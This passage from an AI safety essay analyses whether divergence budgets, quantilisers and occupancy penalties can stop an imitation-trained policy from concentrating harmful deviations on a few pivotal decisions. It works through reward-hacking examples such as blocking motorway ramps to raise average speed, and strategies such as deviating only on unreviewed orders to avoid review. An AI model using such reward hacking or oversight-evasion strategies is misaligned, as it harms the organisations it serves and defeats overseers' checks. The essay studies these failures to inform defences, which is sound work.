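Carey also tested trained quantilisers on three computer-game tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. The quantilisers achieved better true performance than ordinary optimisers on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, at f = 0.01, but somewhat worse on the other two. Carey trained them by behaviour cloning on the highest-scoring demonstrations, and warns that the guarantee applies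 to the exact quantiliser, not to a learned approximation. Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence averaged over the demonstrations, so a learned policy with a small training error could still multiply some rare action's probability by far more than 1/f.

### Small probabilities of enormous rewards

A limit on an event's probability does not necessarily limit the expected value. If rewards or losses have no upper limit, an event with negligible probability can dominate the expected value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL budget provides no protection in such cases.

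The result depends on the distribution's tail, the probability of values above a high threshold t. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, a second distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its divergence from the first is arbitrarily close to zero.

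The imitator raises the probability of exceeding a very high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Since each of these rare results is worth more than t, together they add at least about c to the mean. As t increases, the gain remains but the divergence shrinks towards zero. This is the same kind of gamble as with Firm Z, except that the value of a rare result grows faster than the divergence needed per unit of probability.

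Suppose the imitator's reward is the savings recorded in the firm's accounts, in thousands of dollars, and that rare accounting errors produce absurdly large figures. In the manager's runs, let the probability that recorded savings exceed t be 1/t² for every t ≥ 1, so that the average is 2. Recorded savings then exceed 1,000 about one time in a million. If the imitator raises this probability to 1%, it adds about 20 to the average and uses 0.08 nats of divergence. It could instead raise the probability of savings above 1,000,000 from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This also adds about 20 to the average but uses only 0.00015 nats.

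With a lighter tail, a small divergence can no longer raise the average by much. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, raising the probability of results above 1,000 to 1% would add about 10 to the average and require a divergence of about 9.9 nats. A higher threshold would not reduce the divergence needed for the same increase. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed distributions, a bounded divergence implies a bounded mean, and that the mean returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero.

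They are mainly concerned with training language models on a learned reward, which usually includes a penalty for divergence from the original model. They write the reward as the true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, some policies with almost no divergence earn an enormous reward without being more useful than the original model. In the purchasing example, recorded savings would rise sharply while the firm saved no more than before. The same theorem applies if the divergence measures how often policies visit each state instead of how they act.

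This is consistent with the minimum divergence needed to change a probability, because 99,999 runs in 100,000 still look normal in the second version of the accounting example. But it does mean that a KL budget can't limit the expected loss unless something also limits the size of the losses. If the manager's own losses had a heavy tail, an imitator could use the same construction to raise the expected loss without limit. This can't happen to a firm that can lose no more than its total value, because its expected loss is at most that value times the probability of any loss.

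Quantilisers have a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues also consider sampling from the original distribution and keeping only outcomes whose reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantiliser does. If the error in the reward is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average utility of the kept outcomes returns to its original level as the threshold rises. A very selective quantiliser would then be choosing mainly for errors. As f decreased, its worst-case guarantee would weaken and its benefit would vanish.

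It is less clear how often heavy-tailed errors occur. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chat model. The reward distributions were mostly close to normal, which would make them light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also used an optimisation method to search for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

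The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and two small reward models provide little evidence about the rewards that developers use for much larger systems. Even where the errors are heavy-tailed, training might not find the policies that the theorem describes, because many other policies also score well. Bounding the reward would rule out the policies in the theorem, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can create a new problem. A share-trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap, and those are often the ones that matter most in finance.

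### The measures compared

In the table, a limit counts as defeated if a policy can stay within it and still, by choosing where to depart from the demonstrator, either cause with high probability an event that the demonstrator would almost never cause, or raise an expected value without bound.

| Measure | What it limits | Does concentration defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence per decision | The typical gap between the policies | Yes. Forcing the furnace contract adds only 0.0014 nats to the average over 10,000 orders. |
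| Total KL divergence, averaged under the imitator | The probability of every event; certainty costs at least ln(1/p) | No, if the budget is well below ln(1/p). Even choices remain cheap, and gambles are possible. |
| Total KL divergence, averaged under the demonstrator | Mainly the omission of things the demonstrator does | Yes, unless the total is tiny. A 50% chance of a forbidden action costs 0.69 nats, and what follows it is free. |
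| Total variation distance ε over the whole run | The change in any event's probability, to at most ε | No, if ε is small. But an impossible event can reach probability ε. |
| Quantiliser choosing one plan for the whole run | The factor by which any event's probability can grow, to at most 1/f | No, if the event is rare enough that 1/f times its probability is still small. |
| Quantiliser applied to each decision separately | The growth in each action's probability at that decision | Yes. Three decisions with f = 0.01 can multiply a probability by a million. |
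| Total KL divergence, as a limit on expected reward or loss | The mean, if the tail is light | Yes, if the tail is heavy. The policy concentrates on extremely rare runs. |

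## Whether a few decisions carry most of the effect

A divergence budget is most useful to a policy when a few decisions matter far more than the others. A standard measure of how much a decision matters in reinforcement learning is the *advantage* of the action taken. If the imitator takes one action partway through a run and the demonstrator makes every later decision, the advantage of that action is the expected result minus the expected result if the demonstrator had made that decision too.

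Suppose the two steel mills' offers look equally good, but the second mill would earn the firm $10 million more over ten years. The purchasing manager would pick each with probability 0.5, so her expected result lies halfway between the two. Picking the first mill therefore has an advantage of −$5 million, and picking the second, +$5 million. At every decision, the advantages of her possible actions average to zero when weighted by her probabilities. For the choice between white and cream paper, each advantage is close to zero.

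The result can also be an event, scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. An advantage is then a change in probability. If the event is that the first mill gets the steel, picking that mill has an advantage of 0.5. A decision is pivotal for an outcome if some available action has a large advantage, positive or negative.

### Adding up the advantages

The *performance-difference lemma*, usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, turns the gap between two policies into a sum over decisions:

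result with imitator − result with demonstrator = E[ A(1) + A(2) + … + A(10,000) ]

A(1) is the advantage of the action the imitator takes at decision 1, and so on. As in the chain rule for divergence, the expectation is over the histories the imitator's own actions produce.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses a short proof based on policies that hand over control partway through a run. In the first policy, the manager makes all 10,000 decisions. In the second, the imitator makes decision 1 and the manager makes the remaining 9,999. In the third, the imitator makes the first two, and so on until the imitator makes them all. Each policy differs from the one before it at a single decision, since in both the imitator makes every earlier decision and the manager makes every later one. Their results therefore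 differ by the expected advantage at that decision. The 10,000 differences add up to the difference between the results of the first and last policies, because the results in between cancel.

Premise 2 of the concentrated-deviation argument is that the advantages available at different decisions are very unequal. A comparison of two firms, each with $10 million at stake, shows how much this inequality helps a policy. At one, the whole amount depends on the steel contract. At the other, it is spread evenly over 10,000 unrelated orders, each a choice between two suppliers, one of them $1,000 better than the other. Both managers choose at random with even chances. An imitator that wants to waste money has a budget of 0.02 nats.

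At the first firm, it can raise the worse mill's chance from 50% to 60%, for an expected loss of $1 million. At the second, it does best by raising the worse supplier's chance from 50% to 50.1% on every order, for an expected loss of $10,000. Using the whole budget on one order would produce an expected loss of $100. Concentration is therefore a poor strategy when all decisions matter equally. For small budgets and 50-50 choices, the achievable loss is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared stakes, so a decision with ten times the stake counts a hundred times as much in that sum.

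Because the advantage assumes that the demonstrator takes over after each decision, it can place the harm at a later decision than one might expect. Suppose the imitator arranges to be the only one who approves payments, then empties the firm's account the next day. The arrangement has an advantage near zero, since the manager would have approved payments honestly. The theft has a very large negative advantage. The lemma includes the theft because it happens in a history that the imitator produced. But someone searching the manager's own records for pivotal decisions would not find this one, because she never had sole control of the account.

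### One error that spoils the rest

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that compounding errors can add at most T²ε to an imitator's total loss, where T is the number of decisions in a run and ε is the imitator's error rate, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. Suppose a run has 1,000 decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the error rate is 0.001. This amounts to one expected error per run, yet the limit is 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, the highest total loss possible.

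An imitator can reach this limit. If it always errs at the first of 1,000 decisions and never at the others, its average error rate is 0.001. If that error spoils every step, the total loss is 1,000, whereas the same error at the last decision would produce a loss of 1.

Milder versions also cause many errors. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training, it always receives the correct previous item and errs at a rate of ε. When it must use its own previous output, one wrong prediction makes the following ones wrong too, until another error reverses the effect. Their formula gives about 284 wrong predictions in a sequence of 1,000 when ε is 0.001.

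These results show that a low error rate can still lead to a very bad outcome, but they don't establish premise 2. Suppose an error at any of the 1,000 decisions spoils that decision and every later one. An imitator that errs at random, with probability 0.001 at each decision, then spoils about 368 decisions on average. Deliberately erring at the first decision spoils all 1,000, which is less than three times as many. Choosing when to err matters little here because an error at almost any early decision spoils most of the sequence.

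If only an error at the first decision has lasting effects, and any other error adds a loss of 1, the random imitator's expected loss falls to about 2, while the deliberate imitator's stays at 1,000. Concentrated deviation makes the most difference when most errors do little harm, which is also when an imitator's ordinary record looks most reassuring.

### When the demonstrator can recover

Ross and colleagues also consider the case where no single error can add much to the total cost. Let u be the most that any one action can add when the demonstrator takes over afterwards. The imitator's extra cost is then at most uTε, which is the expected number of errors, Tε, multiplied by the most that one error can add. Over 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 5 if u is 5, and 1,000 if u is 1,000.

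The error rate in this formula is averaged over the situations that the imitator gets into, which recordings of the demonstrator may not contain. The paper's training method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. Developers first train an imitator on recordings of the demonstrator. They then run the imitator, ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation it reached, add her answers to the data and train again. In tests on a racing game, a Super Mario game and handwriting recognition, DAgger did as well as or better than earlier methods. In theory, the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to uT, so it also takes longer when errors are hard to undo.

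u stays small if the demonstrator can soon get back to about where she would have been without the error. For example, if the effect of a wrong action is at most 1 at first and shrinks by 10% at every step, its total cost is at most 10, however long the run. In the worst case, u is as large as the run is long, and the limit is no better than T²ε.

A small u rules out pivotal decisions for the cost in question. A large u doesn't show how many decisions offer terrible actions, because one such action in one reachable history is enough to produce it. The value of u also depends on whose costs one counts. A $50,000 order may be trivial for the manager's firm but determine whether a small supplier survives.

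### Learning whole trajectories

Later theory found that errors need not compound so badly, even when nobody can recover from them. Cao and Xie (2026) summarise the main result, which Foster and colleagues published in 2024, in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. Earlier analyses counted wrong actions and found that an imitator trained on n complete runs could fall short of the demonstrator by an amount proportional to T²/n. Foster and colleagues analysed training with the *log loss*, which penalises the imitator by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's choice.

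Let |Π| be the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the demonstrator's. With log loss, the shortfall is at most proportional to T × ln|Π|/n if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and to T × √(ln|Π|/n) if she acts partly at random. With a million candidates and n = 10,000 recorded runs, these bounds are about 0.14% and 3.7% of the maximum possible reward, ignoring constant factors.

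The length of the run appears only once because the log losses over a run sum to the negative log probability of the whole trajectory, leaving out the probabilities of the world's responses, which are the same for every candidate policy. Training therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable. With enough recordings, that policy's distribution over whole trajectories is close to the demonstrator's. The shortfall is at most T times the total variation distance between the two distributions. This bound holds even if every run that goes differently loses everything, so it already covers the worst pivotal decisions.

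The guarantee is hard to obtain for a purchasing manager, though. Her 10,000 orders make up one run, so n is 1. The number of candidate policies may also be enormous. If each of her T decisions needed its own rule, chosen from k possibilities, there would be kᵀ candidates. The logarithm of kᵀ is T × ln k, so the shortfall would again grow with T². Using one rule for all decisions avoids this, but we may learn very little from how she chooses gloves about how she would choose a steel mill.

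Cao and Xie extend the analysis to robots and other machines whose actions are continuous, such as setting the angle of a joint. Developers often round these actions to a fixed list of values so that they can use the same kind of network as in a language model. More demonstrations do not remove the rounding error. To limit its growth, Cao and Xie need two further conditions. The demonstrator's behaviour must change smoothly between nearby states, and the world must be stable, meaning that a small difference in actions causes only a limited difference in later states. In the most favourable version, the effect shrinks by a constant factor at every step, much as in the example where u is at most 10.

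They also show that rounding can cause very little error in situations the demonstrator encounters but still lead to large losses if the rounded policy jumps abruptly between nearby states. With a method that adds model-based corrections, the rounded policy no longer needs to be smooth, but the result still depends on how disturbances spread. So although log loss solves part of the original problem, it still matters whether people or physical systems recover from small departures.

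### Low-stakes settings

Christiano's ρ, from *Low stakes alignment*, is nearly the same as u, except that it assumes the system acts as intended afterwards. Christiano uses the low-stakes condition to study how to find a good objective separately from how to make a system robust. If no small set of decisions matters much, rare failures add up to serious harm only slowly, and developers can correct them through further training before that happens. A system that still causes serious harm must then have been trained towards the wrong objective.

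The delay before retraining matters as much as the size of each decision. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a page of personal notes on Christiano's idea, supposes a delay of one to three months. If the manager places her 10,000 orders over five years, she places about 167 a month. Each order is still worth at most a ten-thousandth of the firm, but a one-month delay raises the limit from Christiano's formula from the earlier 1% of the firm's value to about 167%, which rules out nothing.

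Sorting email, recommending songs and drafting letters that a person reads before sending probably meet the condition, as do most of the manager's orders. Signing a ten-year contract, deleting the only copy of a database or injecting a drug may not, because the harm can occur before anyone can correct it. Many jobs contain both kinds of decision. An assistant that drafts letters is in a low-stakes setting until someone lets it send them.

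The number of copies also matters. If 10,000 firms use the same imitator, and all the copies switch to one unsound supplier in the same week, each firm's decision is minor, but the supplier's collapse could stop production across an industry. A developer checking whether stakes are low would have to treat those simultaneous choices as one large decision.

### Reviews, spare suppliers and second chances

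Real organisations probably have fewer pivotal decisions than these examples suggest, because they often know which decisions are dangerous and make sure no single one can ruin them. Suppose a director reviews every large contract and rejects a bad one nine times in ten, and the manager chooses the better mill after a rejection. If an imitator tries to pick the worse mill, the expected loss relative to picking the better one is then $1 million instead of $10 million.

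Being able to reverse a decision limits the loss in a similar way. If the firm can cancel the contract for $200,000 and would notice the problem within a month, it risks the fee plus one month's losses. Splitting orders between two mills also limits the loss, because the firm can keep producing when either one fails.

Shared decisions are also less sensitive to any one participant. On a nine-member board, a single vote changes the result about 27% of the time if the other eight members are equally likely to vote either way. If each of them has an 80% chance of voting in favour, that falls to less than 5%. People outside the firm also compensate for its bad decisions. If a bad steel contract forces a bicycle factory to close, the owners lose a lot of money, but customers may barely notice because competitors can sell more bicycles.

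These protections all reduce advantages, because an action's advantage includes the effect of how everyone reacts to it. Protections that work most of the time may be enough for ordinary errors, but a policy that chooses when to deviate can look for the exceptions. If the director reviews 99.9% of the manager's 10,000 decisions, ten go unreviewed. A policy that can identify those ten can avoid review by deviating only on them, provided that at least one has high enough stakes.

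Redundancy also protects less when a single failure can affect several safeguards. The director gives little protection if she reads only the imitator's summary of each contract, and a nine-member board is no safer than a single person if the same program advises all nine. Some decisions also weaken the protections themselves. Giving up the second mill or agreeing to a contract without a cancellation clause may do little harm while the manager is in charge, but it makes a later departure much more damaging.

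Premise 2 is therefore false for a particular outcome only if the protections hold at every decision that could otherwise determine that outcome. Good average protection makes pivotal decisions rarer, so a policy's ability to recognise them matters more.

### Limiting which situations a policy reaches

A limit on actions gives the steel contract and the printer paper the same weight. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes limiting the situations a policy reaches instead. It studies programs that maximise a *proxy reward*, an imperfect substitute for what the designers want. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward in the situations a trusted *base policy* reaches, but the correlation can break down elsewhere. The paper defines *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does.

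In one example, a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Its proxy reward is the average speed, which usually goes with shorter journey times. The program learns to block the motorway's entry ramps. Cars already on the motorway drive faster, so the average speed rises, but those on the ramps never arrive.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a small change in the action probabilities at a single state can make bad states much more likely later. In their proof's example, a policy usually begins in a good state and at each step may fall into a bad one, from which it cannot return. The base policy falls with probability 0.01 per step, and an alternative policy falls with probability 0.02. The discount factor is 0.99, so each step has 1% less weight than the one before. Excluding states where both policies always act alike, the discounted share of time in the bad state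 is 50% under the base policy and 67% under the alternative, although the divergence at the good state is only about 0.004 nats per visit.

As the discount factor approaches 1, both probabilities of falling go to zero, and so does the average divergence per step. The share of time in the bad state still rises from a half to two-thirds. The paper concludes that almost every penalty on the average difference in action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

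The total divergence does not disappear in the same way. A policy that leaves the good state with probability 0.02 per step visits it about 50 times, so the divergence adds up to about 0.2 nats over an undiscounted run. This total stays almost the same however small the two probabilities become. The policy can therefore satisfy a limit on average divergence, but a small enough limit on the total would rule it out. The policy also spreads its departures over many visits to one state, so it is closer to a slight, repeated tilt than to a single departure on the steel contract.

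The proposed remedy uses the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. If the state includes which mill holds the steel contract, always choosing the first mill affects nearly every step of the next ten years. Always choosing white paper for one particular order affects only that order out of 10,000. Comparing occupancy measures therefore gives the choice of mill far more weight, even though the two changes have the same KL divergence.

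How long an effect lasts is different from how important it is. If the manager would otherwise have been equally likely to paint the warehouse doors green or blue, always painting them green would count about as much as the steel contract. A brief disaster might count for very little if it left no trace in the recorded state.

### The guarantee and the experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing occupancy measures with the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared). This is the policy's share of time in each state and action divided by the base policy's share, minus 1, averaged over what the policy does. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio instead, so large ratios count for less. On the furnace decision, a χ² budget of 1 would let an imitator raise Firm Z's chance only to about 0.1%, compared with 9.5% under a KL budget of one nat.

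The main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

When r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least 0.25. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 1, the lower limit falls to −0.125, so the true reward may have got worse. The theorem applies only if every action the policy might take in a situation is one the base policy might also take there. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a better policy exists but the lower limit can never rise above zero.

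The proof uses the standard deviation under the base policy to limit how far a change in occupancy can shift an average. It therefore works for heavy-tailed rewards that a KL budget cannot control, as long as their standard deviation is finite. In the earlier example of accounting errors, where the probability of savings above t was 1/t², the standard deviation is infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply.

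Nobody can calculate these divergences exactly in a complicated environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish situations that the policy reaches from those that the base policy reaches. For each situation, its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the shares of time the two policies spend there. They subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward, update the policy, and then retrain the discriminator on the new behaviour.

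The experiments compared the method with penalties on action probabilities in four tasks. They also tested the action penalties on a language model trained with feedback, where the two approaches are the same. The table gives the true reward for the best version of each penalty, and higher numbers are better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
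|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing | Favours saving money on insulin over health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
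| Language model | Uses a smaller, less reliable reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent |

Without a penalty, every program did worse than its base policy. Penalties on actions prevented the worst results but gave no clear improvement over the base policy for insulin or pandemic restrictions. They count harmless and harmful differences alike, so a penalty strong enough to prevent harm can also prevent useful changes. The best occupancy penalties improved on the base policy in all four tasks where they differed from action penalties. In traffic control the margin was small, and one version, based only on states, did much worse than the action penalties.

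Each figure is the median of five training runs at the penalty strength that worked best. Choosing that strength required the true reward, which developers usually can't observe, although occupancy penalties also did well over a wider range of strengths. The experiments are indirect evidence for premise 2. The insulin program gives slightly less insulin on many occasions, and the traffic program keeps blocking the ramps. Both do serious harm through sustained behaviour, so the results don't show how much harm either could have done with only a few departures.

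For language models, an occupancy limit may add nothing. If each action is one token and the state is all the text so far, only one sequence of tokens can lead to any given state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the divergences at each token, so a token that changes the course of a conversation gets no extra weight. In the experiment from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, the early departures that led to lasting silence would have counted just as they did in the original budget. The same problem arises for the purchasing manager if the state is her entire order history. An occupancy limit can give the steel contract more weight only if the state records who supplies the steel and omits details such as who supplied the paper last March. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of limit to differ for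 language-model agents trained over several turns of conversation or with tools.

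## Whether a policy can recognise those decisions in time

Even if two of the purchasing manager's 10,000 orders determine her firm's future, an imitator can exploit them only if it recognises them in time. While the choice is still open, it has to detect that the decision is sensitive, meaning that different actions would lead to very different results, and identify which action leads to the result it is steering towards.

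People often have one of these abilities without the others. A new clerk who opens the two steel offers can see that ten years of supply matters but not know which mill is sounder. A banker may know that the second mill is nearly insolvent but not that the firm is about to choose a mill. An auditor who works everything out a month after the signing is too late to affect the choice.

### Sensitive but unpredictable

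A simple chaotic system shows why noticing sensitivity isn't enough. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and subtract 1 if the result is 1 or more. Repeating this turns 0.3 into 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Suppose a policy's goal is for the final number to be above one half, and it may add up to 0.001 to the number once. The effect of the addition doubles at every step. If the policy acts with five steps left, it can shift the final number by at most 0.032, which rarely changes whether the number ends above one half. If it acts with nine steps left, it can shift the final number by up to 0.512, which is enough to put it above one half wherever it would otherwise have ended.

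Any error in measuring the number also doubles at each step. Suppose the policy's measurement narrows the number to a window one millionth wide. After 19 steps the window is 0.52 wide, and a well-chosen addition still succeeds about 95% of the time. After 20 steps the window covers the whole range, and the best possible success rate drops to 52%. Measuring the number a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten steps.

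A policy that acts 40 steps ahead can completely change the number with a tiny addition, but every choice gives it the same even chance of success. Each choice therefore has an advantage of about zero when averaged over what the policy doesn't know. The policy would do better to wait until between 9 and 19 steps remain, when the addition is large enough to matter and the result is still predictable. The manager's choice between two warehouse sites, which would eventually determine who runs the firm, is like acting 40 steps ahead.

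Greater intelligence doesn't help if the necessary information is unavailable. Cohen made this point in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, an exchange with Christiano about simulated civilisations that try to influence a universal predictor. In Cohen's example, a civilisation has to guess how the program running its world produces output. The program has 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings, and nothing inside the world reveals which settings are in use. There are 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸, so even a very intelligent civilisation would almost certainly fail to guess the exact one.

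Christiano accepted the limit but denied that the civilisation needed an exact guess. It could ignore the output rules that were beyond its influence and act on many of the others at once. Similarly, a policy that aims to bankrupt the manager's firm may not know which of the two steel mills will fail, but it can agree to pay for several years of steel in advance, whichever mill wins. Unpredictability stops a policy from steering an outcome only if no available action favours the policy's aim across most of the possibilities.

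### Announced in advance or obvious afterwards

Votes, signatures and launches come with a date and a list of options, as does the steel tender, so a policy can prepare for them.

Other decisions look pivotal only in hindsight. Suppose the manager buys a $40 valve from a new supplier, the valve fails, and the resulting fire destroys a $50 million factory. Anyone who traces the fire back to the valve will conclude that this was the most important order she ever placed. When she placed it, it was one of several thousand similar orders. If each of the new supplier's valves has a one in 100,000 chance of causing such a fire, buying one adds an expected loss of $500. An imitator trying to burn down the factory could not have picked out this order without knowing something about that particular valve.

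A decisive step can be hard to find even with the whole record available. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied AI agents that fix software faults. They took 47 failed runs by one agent and restarted the agent from many points along each run, about 331 times per run, to estimate its chance of success from each point. They defined the decisive step as the one where this chance fell the most. In a deterministic environment, this fall is the negative of the action's advantage, with the agent itself as the demonstrator.

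The researchers also gave the records to four language models from OpenAI and asked each to find the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The researchers measured how the chance of success changed at 95 of the steps the models had picked, and at 64 of them it didn't fall. A human annotator examined 30 of the runs and found the decisive step in two of them.

Models would probably do better than these figures suggest if asked directly for the step that most reduced the chance of success, which need not be the first mistake. Also, about two-thirds of the steps the models picked came from failures in which no single step accounted for half the loss. The estimates are noisy too. When the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points with eight restarts and 9 with 32. But the models could see how each run ended, an advantage that a policy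 would lack.

In principle, a policy could look ahead by using restarts to simulate each option many times and compare the results. Shen and colleagues could do this because their agent ran in a computer environment they could copy, and even there they failed to exactly reproduce 24 of 94 runs. Nobody can copy a firm and its suppliers, so an imitator of the purchasing manager would have to rely on its own model of them.

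Models' judgements can narrow the search for critical steps. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, started with failed runs by a small research agent. At each step, a stronger model proposed five other actions, and a scoring model rated all six. Where the original scored low and an alternative scored high, the researchers substituted the alternative and let the agent finish by itself. If it succeeded, they treated the step as critical. Training on these steps, which made up 16% of the total, raised the agent's score on a set of research questions by 37% relative to its earlier version.

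A successful rerun does not prove that the step was critical. If the agent would have succeeded 30% of the time from that point anyway, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five reruns would succeed. The search also began after the agent had failed, so it doesn't show that the scoring model could have identified the critical steps in advance.

Other researchers make forecasts while a run is still in progress. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a way to estimate an unfinished run's chance of success by comparing it with completed runs of the same task. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) studies how to predict failures by agents that use websites. A forecast that a run will probably fail doesn't identify the coming decision that could change the outcome. To identify that decision, the forecaster would have to compare the chance of success after each available action,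 including rare ones. If the manager would hire Firm Z one time in a million, almost no earlier runs show what happens when she does.

### The cost of false alarms

A policy with poor foresight can still succeed if it can make several attempts. Suppose it has a budget of 14 nats and departs from the manager's choices by forcing actions that she would take 1% of the time. Each departure uses ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, so the policy has three attempts. If one in five of the decisions it flags is pivotal, and the attempts are independent, its chance of finding at least one pivotal decision is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

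The table shows how this chance depends on the policy's accuracy and on how likely the manager was to take the same action.

| Share of flagged decisions that are pivotal | 50% action (20 attempts) | 10% action (6 attempts) | 1% action (3 attempts) | One-in-a-million action (1 attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 20% | 99% | 74% | 49% | 20% |
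| 50% | Almost 100% | 98% | 88% | 50% |

An accuracy of one in five is hard to reach when pivotal decisions are rare. Suppose the policy recognises both pivotal contracts but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,998 orders. That produces about 100 false alarms, so its chance of success with three attempts is about 6%. To be right one time in five, it could wrongly flag at most eight orders, fewer than one in a thousand.

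The 49% figure also holds only if the policy always picks the right action at a pivotal decision. If it does so only half the time, its chance of getting at least one right falls to 27%. Its mistakes also may not be independent. It might flag every long contract because it wrongly believes that long contracts are difficult to cancel. If all three attempts depend on the same belief, they succeed or fail together, so three attempts are no better than one.

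On the other hand, if the policy can tell when an attempt has worked, it can stop there and save the rest of its budget. Because the budget limits the average over many runs, the policy can use these savings for a fourth attempt in runs where the first three fail. It then uses 13.6 nats on average, and its chance of success rises to 59%. With an average of a little over 23 nats, it could keep trying until it succeeded, provided it didn't run out of decisions to try.

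### Advice on a budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a harmless version of the same problem. A "teacher" program that had already learned a game watched a "student" program learn it, and could suggest the right move a limited number of times. In Pac-Man, the teacher had 1,000 suggestions to use across hundreds of practice games, and a single well-played game took about 2,000 moves.

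From its own training, the teacher had an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it could still earn after taking action a in situation s. Torrey and Taylor measured the importance of a situation by the gap between the best and worst actions:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Some teachers gave all their suggestions at the start. Others saved them for situations above a threshold of importance. In one Pac-Man experiment, early suggestions did not significantly speed up the student's learning, but the same number given at important moments did. The teacher did better still when the student announced its moves in advance, which let the teacher save its suggestions for important moments when the student was about to make a mistake. Predicting the student's moves with 86% accuracy also worked better than relying on importance alone.

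Choosing important moments didn't always help. When teacher and student used different learning methods, saving suggestions for those moments sometimes had no significant benefit over giving them early. When the teacher had a cruder description of the maze than the student, advising by importance alone worked no better than giving no advice. The effects were also smaller in Mountain Car, where the teacher could give 100 suggestions. In that task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and no single move decides the outcome.

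Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of programs and reported the best, which a policy with only one run could not do. Their teacher had also learned its Q-values by playing the same game many times. Before the student moved, it could use these values to calculate whether the situation was sensitive and which move was best. The purchasing manager's imitator may see only one ten-year steel tender.

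The gap between the best and worst actions also doesn't measure how much divergence a departure would require. If an imitator valued its preferred result equally at both contracts, forcing the steel contract would raise the probability of success by 0.5 for 0.69 nats, or 0.72 per nat. Forcing the furnace contract would raise it by almost 1 for 13.8 nats, or 0.07 per nat. A policy choosing where to use its divergence budget would therefore prefer the steel contract, although the furnace contract has the larger effect.

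*Reinforcement learning agents providing advice in complex video games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) later added the strategy game StarCraft. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) returned to Pac-Man and found that, when judging advice, the spread of a teacher's scores relative to their average matters as well as the average itself.

### Guarding the same decisions

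If the imitator can tell that the steel contract is pivotal, a director who knows as much can tell too, and she can have the manager make that decision instead. Guarding a decision takes less knowledge than exploiting it, because the director only has to notice that the contract is sensitive and step in before it is signed. She doesn't need to know which mill is better. Even if only the imitator knows that the second mill is nearly insolvent, handing the choice back to the manager leaves the firm no worse off than it would be without an imitator.

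The director can also tolerate many more false alarms than the imitator can. Reviewing 100 harmless orders might take her a few days, whereas an imitator with a budget of 14 nats uses it up after three attempts at actions with 1% probability. If she guards every large or announced decision, the imitator has to search among ordinary orders. If the share of its flagged decisions that are pivotal drops from one in five to one in a hundred there, its chance of success with three attempts falls from 49% to 3%.

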